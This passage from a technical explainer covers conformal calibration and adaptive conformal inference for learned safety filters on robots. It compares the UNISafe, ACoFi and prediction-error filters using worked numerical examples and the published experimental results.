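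The remedy is to use each independent recording only once. A team can match its recordings at random and take one similar pair from each match, without looking at the scores. It then needs at least 18 recordings for α = 0.1 and 398 for α = 0.005, and more if some matches contain no similar pair. Collecting that many recordings is much harder on a real robot arm than in simulation.

Mootz and colleagues did the equivalent for single hazards, choosing one at random from each of 598 recordings. The threshold depends on which hazards they chose, so they repeated the choice 200 times. In the middle 80% of the repetitions, the filter on the planner's encoder refused between 26% and 34% of safe actions. A team that picked the threshold with the fewest refusals would lose the guarantee.

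### One score per run

Successive camera images from the same run are nearly identical, so treating them as separate failures overstates how much evidence a team has. Suppose ten recorded failures contribute 20 frames each, and all frames of a recording have the same score. For α = 0.01, the quantile rule picks the 199th smallest of the 200 scores, which is the score of the highest-scoring recording. A new failure has a 1/11 chance of scoring higher than all ten recordings, so the real miss rate is about 9% instead of the intended 1%.

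Run-level calibration avoids this by using one score per run. For a warning system, a natural choice is the lowest score the failed run reached while there was still time to react. If δ is the k-th smallest of these scores and the runs are exchangeable, the system warns in time for at least 1 − α of new failed runs. N is now the number of failed runs, so α = 0.01 requires 99 of them, however many frames each contains.

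A quantity that should stay small throughout a run, such as a prediction error, would normally be summarised by its maximum. But one noisy step can determine the maximum. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, instead take the value that only a small share τ of the run's steps exceed. They then apply the quantile rule across runs, which gives

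P(at most a share τ of the steps in a new run exceed the threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

With τ = 0.05 and a run of 200 steps, ten steps may exceed the threshold. If a robot takes 15 steps per second and the ten are consecutive, the guarantee allows it to be wrong for two thirds of a second, which can be long enough to drop a glass.

### Photographs from a different mix

Users may choose failure photographs that differ from those in the calibration pairs. Suppose 32 of 40 calibration pairs show the front of the table and eight show the back. The projector is less accurate at the back, so every pair there scores higher than every pair at the front. For α = 0.1, δ is the 37th smallest score, which is the fifth smallest of the eight at the back. A new failure at the back scores above δ with probability 4/9. If users choose the back half of the time, the overall miss rate is 22%.

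If the team knows how the mix has changed, it can correct for this with weights. Let r be the likelihood ratio, which is how common a kind of example is in use divided by how common it is in the calibration data. Each calibration failure receives the weight

wᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + … + r_N + r_new),

and δ is the lowest score at which the calibration failures scoring no higher have a total weight of at least 1 − α. If all ratios are equal, this is the ordinary quantile rule. As Angelopoulos and colleagues recount, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed the method in 2019.

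Weighting works because the rank argument requires only that we know the probability that each example is the new one, and these probabilities can differ. Suppose we see the N + 1 examples without their order. If N of them are independent draws from a distribution p and one is a draw from q, the chance that a particular example x came from q is proportional to r(x) = q(x)/p(x). We use these chances as the weights, so a set of examples with total weight at least 1 − α contains the new failure with probability at least 1 − α.

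In the example, the back makes up a fifth of the calibration pairs and half of the uses, so a pair at the back has four times the ratio of a pair at the front. Only the relative sizes of the ratios matter, so we can set them to 4 and 1. When the user's photograph shows the back, the ratios, including the new pair's, add up to 32 + 8 × 4 + 4 = 68, and δ has to cover 90% of this, or 61.2. The front pairs and the seven lowest-scoring back pairs add up to only 60, so δ is the highest of all 40 scores. A new failure at the back then exceeds δ with probability 1/9, and the overall miss rate falls to 5.6%.

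Weighting makes the 40 pairs only about as informative as 26 unweighted ones, by a standard rule of thumb that divides the square of the sum of the ratios by the sum of their squares. If the user photographed a spot with a ratio of 10, the new example would have 13.5% of the total weight. The calibration pairs would then have only 86.5%, which is short of the required 90%, so the system would treat every state as a failure.

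The method also needs the ratio, at least up to a constant factor. A company could use past jobs to estimate how often its users choose each part of the table, but it would still have to assume that failures in the same part produce the same scores in calibration and in use. If no calibration pair shows broken glass, no finite weight can make the pairs represent it.

### Gradual changes of unknown size

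A camera lens that slowly collects dust changes the scores in a way that nobody can express as a likelihood ratio. The team can still give recent failures more weight. Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, bound how much coverage such a procedure can lose. For weights fixed in advance that add up to 1, including a weight for the new failure that is at least as large as any other,

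coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + w_N d_N).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the list of all N + 1 scores and the distribution of the same list with the i-th and the new score swapped. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the scores are exchangeable, swapping them does not change the distribution, so every dᵢ is 0 and the usual guarantee holds.

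Suppose a team recorded one failure a day for 100 days, and each day of age adds 0.002 to the distance. With equal weights, the bound subtracts about 0.10, so at α = 0.1 the guaranteed coverage is 80%. If the weights fall by 3% per day of age, the bound subtracts about 0.055 and the guaranteed coverage rises to 84.5%. But if the weights fell by 12% a day, the new failure would have about 12% of the total weight, which is more than α, so no finite threshold would reach 90%.

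Nobody knows these distances for a real robot, so the bound is more useful for choosing weights than for certifying a miss rate. Because dᵢ compares scores, not images, the bound is also less pessimistic than it may look. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that two sets of images can be easy to tell apart while their scores have similar distributions. Dust that alters every pixel may hardly change the similarities. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives generally tighter bounds that use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, instead of total variation.

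### Changes that the filter causes

A filter changes the robot's behaviour and therefore the states it visits. If a team records its calibration failures without a filter, the recordings contain no states in which a fallback policy has just pulled the arm back. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) base their theorem on the assumption that runs in use are exchangeable with calibration runs. They write that their own filter can violate this assumption if the calibration set lacks recovery actions.

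A planner can increase the risk further by searching for actions that the filter accepts. Suppose it proposes ten dangerous actions, and the filter has a 10% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that the filter accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The true figure is probably lower because similar actions usually have similar scores, but it can still exceed the 10% miss rate for single actions.

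Calibration failures could be collected while the filter is running, so that they better match use, but a good filter leaves few to collect, and each new threshold changes the behaviour again. Feldman and colleagues' guarantee avoids the problem by covering only the time up to the first warning.

### Adjusting the miss rate during use

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α in the quantile rule with a working value αₜ, which they update after every prediction:

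αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + κ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction at step t was wrong, which for a failure threshold means missing a true failure, and 0 if it was right. The step size is κ. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the system more cautious, and a recognised failure raises it slightly. The system treats every state as a failure if αₜ falls to 0 or below, and no state as a failure if αₜ reaches 1.

The run below uses the nineteen photographs from the earlier example, with α = 0.1 and κ = 0.05. For simplicity, the list stays fixed, although the method would normally add each new score to it.

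| Step | αₜ | Similarity cut-off | Similarity of the new failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.63 | 0.58 | missed |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.52 | 0.71 | recognised |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.52 | 0.49 | missed |
| 4 | 0.015 | none | 0.66 | recognised |
| 5 | 0.020 | none | 0.80 | recognised |

Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.045 and each recognised failure raises it by 0.005, so nine recognised failures make up for one miss. After step 3, αₜ is too low for a list of nineteen, so the system treats every state as a failure until αₜ returns to 0.05 at step 11.

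The long-run bound follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps, αₜ changes by κ times the sum of α − errₜ, so

average error − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (κT).

The working value can't drift far. Once it is below 0, the system makes no more misses and the value rises again, and above 1 the reverse happens. It therefore always lies between −κ and 1 + κ, which gives

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + κ) / (κT).

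With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 19/T, so it takes 1,900 steps to guarantee an average error within one percentage point of the target. The bound is much tighter in the dangerous direction, where the average error is above the target. Since α_{T+1} is at least −κ, the average error exceeds α by at most (α₁ + κ)/(κT), or 3/T. In any T steps there are therefore at most 0.1T + 3 misses, even if an adversary chooses the data.

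*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, also bounds the error over shorter periods and adapts to the size of the change. Their original analysis of such periods assumed the size of the change was known. Other versions shrink the step size over time, so the threshold settles at the right quantile if the scores are independent draws from one distribution (*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, 2026).

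### Why one fatal error can satisfy the bound

A long-run average does not show when errors occur or how bad they are. A system that treats every state as a failure in nine of every ten steps, and no state as a failure in the tenth, would have an average miss rate of about 10% without using the camera images. A robot that breaks a glass in its first step also satisfies the bound, because the bound allows three extra misses at any time. Even with a tiny α, such as α and α₁ at 0.001 with κ = 0.05, the bound still permits one miss in the first step. The update makes the system more cautious only after the miss, which does not help if that failure ends the run.

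Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, criticise the standard update for reacting the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace errₜ with errₜ(1 + b·cₜ), where cₜ is the harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and b sets the weight given to harm. With b = 2, κ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a miss that causes the greatest possible harm lowers αₜ by 0.145 instead of 0.045. They prove long-run bounds on both the frequency of violations and the average harm. The method helps a system that can recover from a violation, but the stronger reaction still comes after the harm.

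The update is also hard to apply in practice, because it depends on whether the last prediction was wrong, and a safety filter often prevents anyone from finding out. If the filter stops the arm and the chocolates stay where they are, nobody learns whether the warning was correct or a false alarm. Only the failures that the filter misses are certain to be observed. Adaptive filters therefore need another signal that is available at every step, and the next three filters each use a different one.

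### UNISafe: treating unfamiliar states as failures

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, checks whether the world model knows enough to predict the result of an action. They train five or ten additional networks on the same recordings as the world model, each starting from different random parameters. Every network predicts the next latent state as a bell curve. The filter measures their disagreement as

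u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution),

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all networks predict the same wide curve, both terms are equal and u is zero. The outcome is then random, but the networks agree about how random it is. If they predict narrow curves in different places, the average is much more spread out than any single curve, and u is large.

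The designers add every state with u above a threshold to the failure set before they train the safety value function, so the robot learns to avoid unfamiliar states as well as known failures. They calibrate the threshold at the run level, using only familiar runs because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. The guarantee therefore limits how often the threshold flags familiar runs as unfamiliar but, like any calibration on normal runs, puts no limit on missed hazards.

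In practice the signal was informative. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid two strips at the edges of its arena that it had not entered in any of its 1,000 recordings. With the calibrated threshold on u, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

In a second simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. These are the results from 1,000 starting positions:

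| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The simpler measure, the variance of the networks' average predictions, led to slightly fewer failures but left many more tasks unfinished. Even the better version failed in a fifth of runs, and it intervened about five times as often as the filter that used only the recorded failures.

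UNISafe needs no feedback while the robot is running. Its only information about true failures comes from the labels in its training data, and its threshold stays the same even if the robot starts to fail more often. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation. They suggest that the robot should stop and ask for help if even the fallback action leads to high uncertainty.

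### ACoFi: adapting to errors of the value function

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use the next camera image as feedback. Their filter, ACoFi, starts from a learned function Q(z, a), which estimates the safety value after taking action a in the latent state z. One step later, the filter has seen the result and can compute a better-informed estimate from the discounted Bellman equation:

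R = (1 − λ) s(zₜ) + λ min{s(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁)}.

The score is max(Q − R, 0), the amount by which the filter was too optimistic. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past scores into a margin qₜ, and the filter allows a proposed action only if

Q(z, a) ≥ qₜ + λδ + (1 − λ) s(z).

When λ is close to 1, the threshold is roughly δ plus the value function's recent over-optimism. If it has been accurate, qₜ shrinks towards zero and the filter behaves almost like one with a fixed threshold. In the long run, the over-optimism exceeds the margin on at most a fraction α of steps.

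Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi with α = 0.2 on a simulated car that drove around two obstacles, with random disturbances that were absent from training. When the disturbances affected both speed and steering, the learned safety value fell below the required level in an average of 2.4 steps per run of about 600 with ACoFi, compared with 3.4 with a fixed threshold. When they affected only steering, the averages were 1.7 with ACoFi and 4.8 with the fixed threshold. In a harder simulation with movable obstacles, the fixed threshold led to 140 such steps out of 1,000, and ACoFi with α = 0.1 led to 20. Both filters greatly slowed the task, from 5.9 goals per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi.

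These counts come from the learned value function, not from observed collisions, so they show only that the filter follows its own estimates more closely. ACoFi has no measurement of whether a state was truly unsafe, because Q and R both come from the same learned function. The researchers note that the true state is not revealed at run time, and they call their guarantee soft. The guarantee implies real safety only to the extent that errors in the learned values correlate with changes in true safety.

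### Using observed prediction errors

Cao and Bansal argue that the signals of both UNISafe and ACoFi can stay low when the world model is wrong. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's networks had all learned the car's normal speed, so their predictions still agreed after the car entered the zone, and u stayed below its threshold until the collision. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because its two estimates agreed, since both relied on the same wrong model of how the car moves.

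Their own filter measures the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the next image:

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖.

In the slippery zone, this error rose immediately. Adaptive conformal inference uses past errors to set a radius around the next predicted latent state, and the filter searches for the lowest safety value within that radius. If this value is at or below the threshold, the fallback policy takes over. In the test, it took over early enough to avoid the obstacle.

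Run-level calibration limits the radius, because a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing real. The filter starts with the largest radius allowed and reduces it if the predictions turn out well. The theorem combines both kinds of calibration. With a probability of at least 1 − α_run, where α_run is the level used across calibration runs, the error exceeds the radius in at most a share

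α + τ + (max(α, 1 − α) + κ)/(κT)

of the steps. For the real robot, the researchers used 30 calibration runs, α = 0.2, κ = 0.05, and 0.25 for both τ and α_run. In a run of 100 steps, the theorem then promises only a 75% chance that the radius is too small in no more than 62% of the steps. The evidence for the filter is therefore mainly experimental.

In the hardware test, a Franka arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each of four filters under each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. Under familiar conditions, all filters prevented many failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still prevented most failures, while ACoFi and a filter without adaptation largely did not. When the camera images arrived ten steps (about two thirds of a second) late, the best competing filter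 prevented half as many failures as the new one.

In a simulation where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, UNISafe, rather than Cao and Bansal's filter, had the lowest failure rate once the researchers disturbed the world model. But UNISafe often stalled before finishing the task, because it kept classifying the arm's situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter completed more tasks but took longer to compute, about 40 milliseconds per step compared with 17 or 18 for the others. That is still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

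The prediction error is the only one of the three signals that compares the world model with what actually happened. It requires a new image after every action but no failure label, so this filter also never observes true failures while running. A large error can be harmless, as when the tomato bounced in the dustpan, and the error can be small despite a hazard if the encoder discards the relevant information, such as the cart's position on its track. The error also appears only after events have diverged from the prediction. It could provide a warning in the car example because the slippery zone began some distance before the obstacle. If the ice had begun right at the obstacle, the first large error might have come with the collision.
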